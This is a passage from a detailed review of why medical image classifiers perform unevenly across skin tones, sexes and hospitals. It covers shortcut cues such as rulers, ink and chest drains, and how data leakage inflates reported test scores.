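The matching also worked less well for cancers than you would expect from the overall numbers. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types, such as basal cell carcinoma or melanoma, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 dark-skin cancers were on the team's list of uncommon diagnoses, which includes Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that often looks like a rash. Since only 7 of the light-skin cancers were uncommon, at least 25 of the dark-skin cancers had no partner with the same diagnosis.

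How much of the gap comes from this? Working back from the published rates, DeepDerm caught 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and 6 of the 32 uncommon ones. If the dark-skin group had had the light-skin group's mix of 42 common cancers to 7 uncommon ones, its sensitivity would have been

(42/49) × (5/16) + (7/49) × (6/32) = 0.29

That is still far below 69%, so the mix accounts for about a seventh of DeepDerm's gap. The same calculation raises ModelDerm's sensitivity on dark skin from 12% to 22%, about a third of the way to 41%. Both estimates depend heavily on those 16 common cancers, and detecting one or two more of them would change the results noticeably.

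On common diseases alone, ModelDerm's AUC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin, so its gap disappeared by that measure. DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network, which had trained mostly on images of white patients, still did worse on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues note that ModelDerm's training images were the most varied of the three. This fits the idea that coverage matters, but the result comes from one classifier and 16 cancers.

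### What fine-tuning closed

The team's strongest evidence that the training data are the problem comes from retraining. They fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on DDI, using 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77.

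The gap closed after training on about 394 images, of which only about 29 showed cancers on dark skin. Such a small set could not have helped this much if dark skin simply hid the signs of cancer from a camera. The fine-tuned networks also outperformed the dermatologists on the same images of dark skin.

But besides images of dark skin, DDI gave the networks uncommon diagnoses, labels from biopsies and close-ups taken with Stanford's own clinic phones, and the test images came from the same clinics. DeepDerm's AUC also rose by 0.11 on light skin, which new images of dark skin are unlikely to explain. The experiment shows that the right data can close the gap, but not which property of the data closed it. The result is also less certain than an average over 20 runs suggests, because each split left only about ten dark-skin cancers for testing and all 20 splits reused the same 48.

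Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to close the gap using DeepDerm's old training data. They used three methods that either give more weight to the image sources on which a network does worst or push it to represent all sources alike. None helped, and the AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. This would be expected if the old data lacked the necessary pictures, though the methods balanced the network across image sources rather than skin tones.

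### How a study can separate the causes

At least five things could make a classifier worse on dark skin, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Few training images of dark skin | Train copies of one network on sets that differ only in their share of dark skin |
| A different mix of diseases | Compare patients with the same diagnosis, or reweight the groups to the same mix |
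| Less reliable labels | Relabel a sample by biopsy and examination in person, then train and test again |
| Poorly exposed photographs | Photograph the same patients again with corrected exposure and a colour card |
| Signs that are fainter or look different | Train on large, equal numbers from each group and see whether a gap remains |

DDI rules out some of the simpler explanations. Its labels came from biopsies, so wrong test labels are unlikely to have produced the gap, though DeepDerm's training labels may have contributed. Three dermatologists scored the quality of every photograph and found no significant difference between the light and dark groups. However, a general quality score may miss a loss of contrast that matters for one diagnostic sign. Rulers and pen marks lowered DeepDerm's performance, but they were rarer in the photographs of dark skin, so they can't explain why it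 did worse there.

Researchers can digitally recolour photographs to try to isolate the effect of skin tone, because the lesion and the patient stay the same. In Fast Company Middle East's *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*, the computer engineer Mohamed Akrout describes how his group trained a model on light-skinned patients and then darkened the pictures. The model's accuracy fell sharply. This shows that colour alone can reduce a classifier's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about real patients, because the colour of a disease also varies with skin tone. Eczema that looks pink on light skin can look grey or violet on dark skin, and a darkened photograph of pink eczema may not resemble eczema on either skin tone.

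### Unfamiliar diseases or unfamiliar skin?

Skin tone and disease tend to vary together. A classifier trained on cancers in Vienna may misdiagnose a dark-skinned child with eczema because of the child's skin tone, because its training images included no eczema, or both. In a teledermatology service that Rikhye and colleagues studied in 2025, errors were more closely related to the type of disease than to the patient's demographic group.

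Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the effects of disease and skin tone separately with public data. They removed the final layer from each of four networks, kept the rest fixed, and trained a simple classifier on the features each network computed. They used SCIN, which includes many rashes and infections, to measure the effect of disease, and DDI to measure the effect of skin tone.

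A network trained on cancer images scored a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates across the diagnoses) of 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on seven broad categories of disease in SCIN, where guessing would give 0.14. DermLIP, which was trained on a wide range of skin diseases, fell only from 0.52 to 0.36. The gaps between skin-tone groups on DDI ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 and had no consistent direction. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose network did worst on the darkest.

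A cancer classifier is bound to fail on diseases it has no names for, so the team also compared the features directly, without training anything on them. For each picture, they found the ten with the most similar features, calculated the share that had the same diagnosis, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer network scored 0.42 on cancers but 0.06 on SCIN, where DermLIP scored 0.23. The cancer network had evidently not learned to tell rashes apart.

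That result is convincing, but the comparison with skin tone is weaker. The cancer network was trained on dermoscopic images, while SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 comes from the change of camera. In the skin-tone test, the final classifier was trained on DDI images of every skin tone, much like the fine-tuning that had already closed the gap in 2022. The gap is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, so it can never be negative. With about 15 cancers per group in the test set, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1. Kunwor and colleagues call this part of their study underpowered, and it can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate effect of skin tone.

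The finding still matters to someone with a limited budget, because a hundred more images of melanoma on dark skin would not help a clinic whose patients mostly have scabies and ringworm.

### Redness that nobody marked

Two of the other causes, unreliable labels and real differences in appearance, are difficult to tell apart. Redness, or erythema, is a sign of many skin diseases, and dark pigment can mask it. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, examined how often dermatologists had marked it in SkinCon, a set of 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k with notes on visible signs. They removed near-duplicates and fitted, for each sign, the model

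log-odds(marked) = α_disease + β × dark

where *dark* is 1 for skin types V and VI and 0 for types I and II. Each disease has its own α, so a difference in the mix of diseases cannot affect β. The odds ratio, e^β, was 0.17 for redness. If dermatologists marked redness in 60% of the light-skin images of some disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skin ones. They marked darkened patches more often on dark skin (odds ratio 6.2) and found no clear difference for bumps and scaling, which don't depend on colour.

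A network trained on these notes repeated the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness, although it was not given the patients' skin type. Software for finding wrong labels did not help, because it flags labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, and this model's predictions had the same bias as the labels. On dark skin, the software was three to four times as likely to flag redness that a dermatologist had marked, and only about half as likely to flag a label of no redness. Changing the flagged labels would have made the imbalance worse.

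It remains unclear whether the dermatologists overlooked redness or the photographs did not show it. Li and colleagues compared the notes with captions that other dermatologists had checked, but only 109 images were usable, and the caption writers had seen the same photographs. Settling the question would require examining the patients. Developers need the answer because new notes on old photographs would not help if the redness was never visible in them.

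Label errors may also matter more than the text of the DDI preprint implies. The text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin, but the preprint's table gives 84% and 40%. The table is probably right, because its figures fit the very small p-value that the preprint reports.

### Changing the mix on purpose

The most direct way to test the effect of missing images is to remove some. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, did this by sex and age, which the ISIC archive records far more often than skin tone. They reduced the archive to 35,884 lesions, with no patient appearing twice. They then used an optimisation program to pick the largest training sets that met fixed quotas, such as 95% men and 5% women with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. They built seven mixes, from all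 men to all women, and tested every network trained on them on a set with equal numbers of men and women.

Networks trained only or mainly on men did clearly better on men. The basic network did about equally well on both sexes when its training set was balanced or mostly female. It did better on women when trained only on women, but by a smaller margin. The performance gap between the sexes therefore mostly followed the makeup of the training data, though not symmetrically.

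The results for age were different. Patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUC and those over 80 the lowest, whether the training set skewed young, skewed old or was balanced. The team suggests that wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions on old skin harder to read. If so, more images alone may not close the gap. Another possible reason is that the cancers in the youngest group came mostly from people near 50, while the benign lesions came from all ages in the group, so a network could score well there partly from how old the skin looked. The training set that skewed old was also only half the size of the one that skewed young.

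Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the differences between the sexes were smaller on one of the two outside datasets they tried. They also discuss a study by Sies and colleagues (2022), which found no significant sex gap in a commercial classifier trained on data from more men than women. That classifier learned from more than 150,000 images, while the networks in Raumanns and colleagues' experiment learned from a few thousand, so a large dataset may contain enough images of the smaller group even when the proportions are uneven. If that holds for skin tone, the number of dark-skin images matters more than their percentage.

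### How large is the gap across studies?

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies that compared performance across skin tones. The AUC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for the darker types IV to VI.

This figure deserves little weight. The review lists DDI as having 1,850 images and an AUC of 0.90, but DDI has 656 images, and the three classifiers tested on it had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.67. For two of its six studies, the review had only indirect information about skin tone. One of its rules treats a Taiwanese sample as types III to IV, a range that falls on both sides of the dividing line in its comparison. Elsewhere, the review lists another of the six as reporting accuracy but no AUC. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) nevertheless repeats the figure as context for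 a review of medical AI.

Results differ between individual studies, as one would expect if the gap depends on the classifier and the diseases. HealthDay's *AI Model Exhibits Diagnostic Bias Towards Fitzpatrick I to III Subgroup* (2024) reports that VisualDx, a commercial diagnostic tool, was significantly more sensitive on types I to III than on types IV to VI in a test of 16 common conditions. ModelDerm, however, had no AUC gap on DDI's common diseases. Each classifier needs its own test, because finding no gap in one doesn't rule out a gap in another.

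### General chat models

People now show pictures of skin to general chat models, and nobody outside the companies that make these models can count their training images. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cirone, Akrout and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Vision with 20 prompts on each of three images. The model recognised melanoma on both light and dark skin, but when the researchers darkened a benign mole, it called the mole a melanoma.

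The original letter describes a change to the lesion's pigment, but Akrout, who co-wrote it, later wrote in Fast Company Middle East that they darkened the skin around the mole and left the mole as it was. Very dark colour in a mole is a warning sign, so a doctor might also worry about a mole that had turned darker. The error would be about skin tone only if they darkened the surrounding skin and not the mole. Either way, three images are too few to estimate an error rate.

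Tests of newer models are larger. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 460 lesions from MILK10k, 92 from each of five skin-tone classes. The model's performance was moderate and did not decline systematically on darker skin. With 92 lesions per class, however, the margin of error on accuracy is about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a 10-point gap between two classes. MILK10k has only six lesions from patients with the darkest skin, so the team merged them into the next-darkest class.

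If a model mistakes the colour of dark skin for part of the disease, telling it the skin type might help. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), using ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI images. They submitted each image to each model four times, once without a skin type, once with the correct one and twice with a wrong one, for a total of 5,248 answers. Because they compared answers about the same image, differences between patients could not affect the results. An answer earned three points if the model ranked the true diagnosis first, two if second, one if third and none otherwise (*Supplementary Materials*, 2026).

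Stating the skin type in the prompt did not significantly improve either model's diagnoses. The label may add nothing because the models can already detect how dark the skin is from the picture. They may not have learned how diseases look on dark skin, and stating the skin type doesn't teach them that. Gemini did better than ChatGPT overall, with 2.3 times the odds of a higher score. DDI has been public since 2022, so either model may have trained on some of its pictures.

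### Chest X-rays and the underdiagnosis debate

Diagnostic gaps between groups also appear in chest X-rays, which don't show skin colour, so poor exposure of dark skin and faint redness can't be the cause there. Alluhaibi collected results from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in which sensitivity differed by 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, drew the most attention to this problem. They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often each network returned "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease. The networks made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. A false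 "no finding" is dangerous in a program that sorts X-rays by urgency, because it sends a sick patient to the back of the queue.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in 2022 that flaws in the datasets could produce the same pattern. If the software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports made mistakes more often for one group, the networks would seem to do worse on that group. The test images came from the same collections, so testing could not reveal the problem.

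They also pointed out that disease was more common in some groups than in others. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. In a group where 20% are sick, the odds of disease are (0.2/0.8) × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. In a group where 10% are sick, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × 6 = 0.67, a probability of 40%. At a threshold of 0.5, a network that gives each patient the correct probability will flag patients with this shadow only in the first group. It will miss more disease in the second group and raise fewer false alarms there, although no images are missing and no label is wrong. This requires the network to infer a patient's group, and Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray.

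Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. They took this as a sign that the networks labelled those patients healthy too often, but applying a single threshold to groups with different rates of disease would have a similar effect. DeepDerm similarly caught fewer cancers and flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin. Missed disease harms patients whether the cause is the threshold or gaps in the images, but a hospital can adjust a threshold within days, while collecting new images may take years.

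Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) avoided most of these difficulties by changing only the training data. They trained networks on chest X-rays with different proportions of men and women, then tested them on the same patients. Each sex had its lowest AUC when the training set left it out. Label errors and differences in disease prevalence were the same in every test, so they can't explain why AUC changed with the proportion of men and women in the training data.

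## How do models come to rely on the wrong part of the image?

A network can learn to rely on the wrong part of an image even when its dataset has the right mix of patients. Medical images also show rulers, ink, tubes and traces of the machine that took them. When one of these appears more often with one diagnosis, the network can learn to use it as a shortcut, predicting the diagnosis from that feature instead of from signs of the disease.

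### What training rewards

Suppose doctors at one clinic tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them, and a developer collects 1,000 of the clinic's pictures.

| | Melanoma | Benign | Share that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Without a ruler | 60 | 640 | 9% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A network that gave every lesion a melanoma score of 0.20 would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. Giving pictures with a ruler a score of 0.47 and the rest 0.09 would lower the loss to 0.41. Because training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, it strengthens the response to the ruler. Using only the ruler, the network would reach an AUC of 0.75.

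In practice, a network combines the ruler with the lesion's appearance. Rulers appear beside 70% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign lesions, so a ruler multiplies the odds of melanoma by 70/20, or 3.5, and the absence of one multiplies them by 30/80, or 0.375. (This assumes that among lesions with the same diagnosis, the use of a ruler doesn't depend on appearance.) A lesion that looks 30% likely to be a melanoma then scores 0.60 with a ruler and 0.14 without one. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flags the lesion only if there is a ruler in the picture.

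An ordinary test set would not reveal that a model relies on rulers to identify melanoma. The developer takes the test images from the same collection as the training images, where rulers appear with melanoma just as often, so the shortcut raises the test score too. The errors begin where people use rulers differently. A clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion would get many false alarms, and a person who photographs a melanoma at home without a ruler might get a false all-clear.

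### Ink and scale bars

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before cutting it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how this ink affected a classifier approved for sale in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked images.

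| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

With ink, the classifier flagged 58 of the 107 moles as melanoma, up from 17 without it. The ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left their order mostly intact, so the AUC fell only a little and would not on its own have revealed the rise in false positives.

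The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is almost certainly the cause. The team suspects that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, which fits the result, though the experiment did not test it. The model also did better on cropped pictures than on unmarked ones, perhaps because cropping removes other distractions or makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

Scale bars can reduce diagnostic accuracy even more. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers to pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, a commercial classifier had a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and with the worst one the classifier labelled every mole a melanoma. The lowest AUC was 0.520, close to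 the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This could be because the network learned to associate rulers with melanoma, or because it reacts erratically to shapes that were rare in its training images. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, which fits either explanation. Either way, clinics should keep scale bars out of images meant for the classifier.

### Diagnosis with the lesion hidden

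Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested how much a network could learn from the parts of an image outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, they covered progressively more of each of 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and trained a new network on each version of the set. In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the test after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images.

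| What the team hid | AUC, original background | AUC, background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| The lesion, but not its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| The lesion and its outline, under a black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| About 70% of the picture, under a larger box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The largest box hid all the signs that doctors use, yet the network's AUC was 0.711. When the team made the pictures entirely black, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A network trained on the covered ISIC images scored about as well (0.715) on covered pictures from a teaching atlas, so both collections must contain some of the same cues.

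However, these networks had only the background to learn from, and a network that can see the lesion may rely on the background much less. The team centred each box on the lesion and enlarged it for very big lesions, so a network could still pick up the lesion's position and some information about its size. Some of the surrounding skin is also relevant to diagnosis, since sun damage is a risk factor for skin cancer.

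In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) objected to the rectangular boxes and used masks that kept the lesion's shape. Although doctors consider shape important, the researchers' network did no better than networks given no clinically meaningful information.

To find the cues, the 2020 team went through 3,466 images by hand and noted seven features: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Each was only modestly correlated with malignancy, but weak cues can add up. If five independent features were each 1.5 times as common with cancer, finding all five in an image would multiply the odds of cancer by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. Bissoto and colleagues think the networks more likely used subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. Either way, removing rulers alone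 would not stop the networks from relying on irrelevant cues.

### Hospitals and scanners

Differences in equipment are easier to study in chest X-rays, where the hospital that took each image is on record. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal letter that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but could also identify the source without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

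At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined test contains many pairs of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, which the network can rank correctly by recognising the hospital.

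The team then varied how strongly hospital was linked to disease. Each training set contained 10,000 patients from each source and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

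The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on familiar sources and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09. The scores on familiar sources are uncertain by only about 0.03, and they rose by up to 0.16 although the networks had no more pneumonia cases to learn from. This is the most direct demonstration of the mechanism in medical images.

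The risk remains even when all the images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different makers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

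### Chest drains and COVID-19

Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many X-rays with that label therefore show a patient who already has a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

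The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. But the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet, and an untreated collapse can be fatal. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap for a network trained on CheXpert, whose AUC was 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

The training data for early COVID-19 detectors contained an even easier shortcut. Developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also distinguished the two groups. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites and the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14. Janizek told the University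 of Washington's Allen School (2021) that using separate sources lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

The detector did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the team swapped the left–right markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of an uninfected patient's image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

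Neither training on Spanish images from a single region nor using simpler networks solved the problem. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. The models probably did little harm, since DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent".

### When the cue is the patient

A model clearly shouldn't diagnose pneumonia from a metal letter, but whether it should use age, sex or race is harder to judge. Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recover a patient's recorded race from an X-ray far better than radiologists can. A disease classifier could therefore use race as a shortcut even if its developers never supplied it.

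Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. They froze each network and tested how well a new final layer could predict age, race or sex from the network's features. Networks whose features better predicted these attributes tended to have larger differences between groups in the rate of missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, and 0.71 for race when the task was to find fluid around the lungs.

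The team also tried training methods designed to remove such shortcuts. One method gives more weight to the group on which the network does worst. Another trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the features, and penalises the first network when the guess is correct. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 in how often they missed an enlarged heart. The methods closed this gap at a similar AUC.

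The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. The team compared fairness in the original data with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of finding and patient group. In five, the networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak. One network trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Accuracy did carry over, so a developer who checked only the AUC would not have noticed the loss of fairness.

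Yang and colleagues conclude that networks use demographic traits as shortcuts and are less fair as a result. The networks that encoded these traits least were often the fairest at new hospitals, which supports this view. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode a trait without using it. Some training setting that affects both encoding and fairness could also explain the correlation.

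A model may also perform differently between groups because it relies on a cue that is more common in one of them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant gap between men and women in detecting collapsed lungs, but no significant gap once the same share of men and women in the test set had chest drains. The model seems to have relied on the drain, not the patient's sex. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap was zero, and this one covers only one disease, so it can't explain the gaps by race.

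A third possibility is that the trait is legitimate evidence. Doctors consider age when they diagnose, and if a disease is more common in one group, even correct probabilities will produce different error rates between groups when the same threshold is used for everyone, as Bernhardt and colleagues argued about underdiagnosis. Removing the trait then has a drawback. In Yang and colleagues' tests on recognising healthy X-rays, when networks had more equal error rates, the match between their scores and the true frequency of disease varied more between groups. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital can't assume that a network certified as fair elsewhere will be fair to its own patients.

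### Finding shortcuts and reducing them

The simplest test is occlusion, which means covering part of a picture and checking whether the score changes. It can't separate the effect of the lesion from that of hair or gel bubbles on top of it, and a black patch may change the score just because the network wasn't trained on images with such patches. Heat maps colour the pixels that most affect the score, but they don't identify which feature in those pixels is responsible.

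Editing one feature and leaving the rest alone, as with the scale bars and the swapped markers, gives stronger evidence, but somebody has to suspect the feature first. DeGrave and colleagues found candidate features with a generative network that redrew healthy X-rays to look like COVID-19 ones. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the image borders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one cue each. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the sick and healthy images in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding no differences doesn't rule out cues that the networks weren't built to detect.

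Cropping worked very well against ink, but it discards skin that may be informative. It would also do little about the hospital cues that Zech and colleagues found across most of the X-ray.

Recording the scanner, the department and any visible devices lets developers check each subgroup separately, and can also help with training. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a system that identifies both chest tubes and collapsed lungs. The paper reports comparable performance with and without a tube, though its data included only 39 collapsed lungs without one.

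Software can search for subgroups that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the collapsed-lung images by their features in the network. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with the most errors and 84% in the group with the fewest, so a person comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the problem. The same method failed on bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods sometimes fail because training makes networks less sensitive to irrelevant variation, so their features may not preserve the acquisition differences that an auditor is looking for. The paper examines the frequency content of the images instead.

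Collecting balanced data addresses the cause of the problem. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at both sources, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared. But balancing an existing archive can mean discarding many images. In the ruler example, the developer would have to discard 571 of the 640 benign pictures without a ruler, and this would balance only one cue. For new collections, it is easier to photograph every lesion in the same way.

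Training methods meant to make models unlearn known cues have had limited success. Bissoto, Valle and Avila built a test in which the seven features were linked to the opposite diagnosis from the one in training. A standard network scored an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing. Penalising it for encoding the features raised this only to 0.514, while replacing the background raised it to 0.624. On ordinary atlas images the penalty did better, scoring 0.760 against 0.705 for the replaced background.

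Newer models still have this problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Sourget and colleagues that found the chest-drain effect in several models trained on images paired with text. It also cites a comparison across four X-ray collections, in which no network design was consistently robust and the data mattered more than the design.

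It is still unclear which remedy works best. Alluhaibi found that studies of bias reduction used measures too different to combine, and that only 7 of 87 publications described checking fairness after a system went into use. If a hospital replaces its scanners, a shortcut that its model relies on could suddenly stop working, and without such checks the hospital might not find out.

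## Why do test results overstate performance in the clinic?

A classifier that relies on shortcuts does well on images from the sources it was trained on and worse on others. But a test score can be too high even when the model relies on the right part of the image. Its developers may have tested it on lesions that were also in the training data, on fewer diseases than doctors see in the clinic, or at a threshold that suits only their own patients.

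### Lesions in both the training and the test set

HAM10000's 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions, because doctors photographed many lesions more than once, from different angles or at different magnifications. A developer who splits the images at random will put some lesions in both the training and the test set. This happened with DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 that shrinks each picture to 28 by 28 pixels. Abhishek and colleagues obtained the list of files in each set and found that the training and test sets overlapped by 886 images, from 641 lesions. When they moved every repeated lesion into the training set, the test set lost 778 of its 2,005 images, or 39%.

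The effect of such leakage depends on the share of leaked test images, *f*, and on how much better the model does on them:

reported accuracy = accuracy on new lesions + *f* × (accuracy on leaked lesions − accuracy on new lesions)

If a model got 95% of the leaked lesions right and 75% of the new ones, a test set with 39% leaked images would give an accuracy of 83%, which is 8 points too high.

Scores on DermaMNIST should therefore have fallen after the correction, but they rose. These are the results for one small network:

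| Version | Training images | Test images | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 2,005 | 0.917 | 73.5% |
| Repeated lesions moved to training | 8,215 | 1,227 | 0.946 | 82.5% |
| Tested on separate ISIC 2018 images | 10,015 | 1,511 | 0.892 | 67.6% |

The correction gave the network 17% more training images and also changed the test images, and these figures don't show whether the new test set is easier or harder. Abhishek and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the first two rows. They strongly suspect that leakage inflated the original scores, but their results don't show by how much. A fair measurement would use the same test images for two networks trained on equally large sets, one that includes other pictures of the test lesions and one that doesn't.

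The test sets in the last two rows have no known leaks, yet accuracy differs by 15 points between them. The ISIC 2018 test set includes images from sources outside HAM10000, which probably made it harder. Removing leaks from a dataset therefore doesn't make its test score a good guide to performance elsewhere.

Fitzpatrick17k has the same problem on a larger scale. In the search that exposed its conflicting labels, Abhishek and colleagues compared all 137 million pairs of images and found 1,425 that were extremely similar. A human reviewer judged 1,402 of these to be duplicates, such as cropped, mirrored or lower-resolution copies. Some pictures appeared ten times. Removing duplicates and pictures that did not show skin (including plants and animals) left 11,394 of the original 16,577 images.

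The original benchmark for Fitzpatrick17k also had no separate test set. Its developers chose the best version of each network using the same images they used for the final score. When Abhishek and colleagues repeated the seven original experiments on the cleaned images with a separate test set, accuracy fell in three and rose in four. Accuracy fell from 26.7% to 4.7% on images that a dermatologist had confirmed, and rose from 20.2% to 24.1% on a random sample.

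Abhishek and colleagues attribute the differences to flaws in the old benchmark, but leakage can't explain why four scores rose. The new experiments also used fewer training images and new settings. Even the large fall is hard to interpret. 4.7% of the 215 confirmed images is only ten, and networks trained on the cleaned data did five times as well on the random sample.

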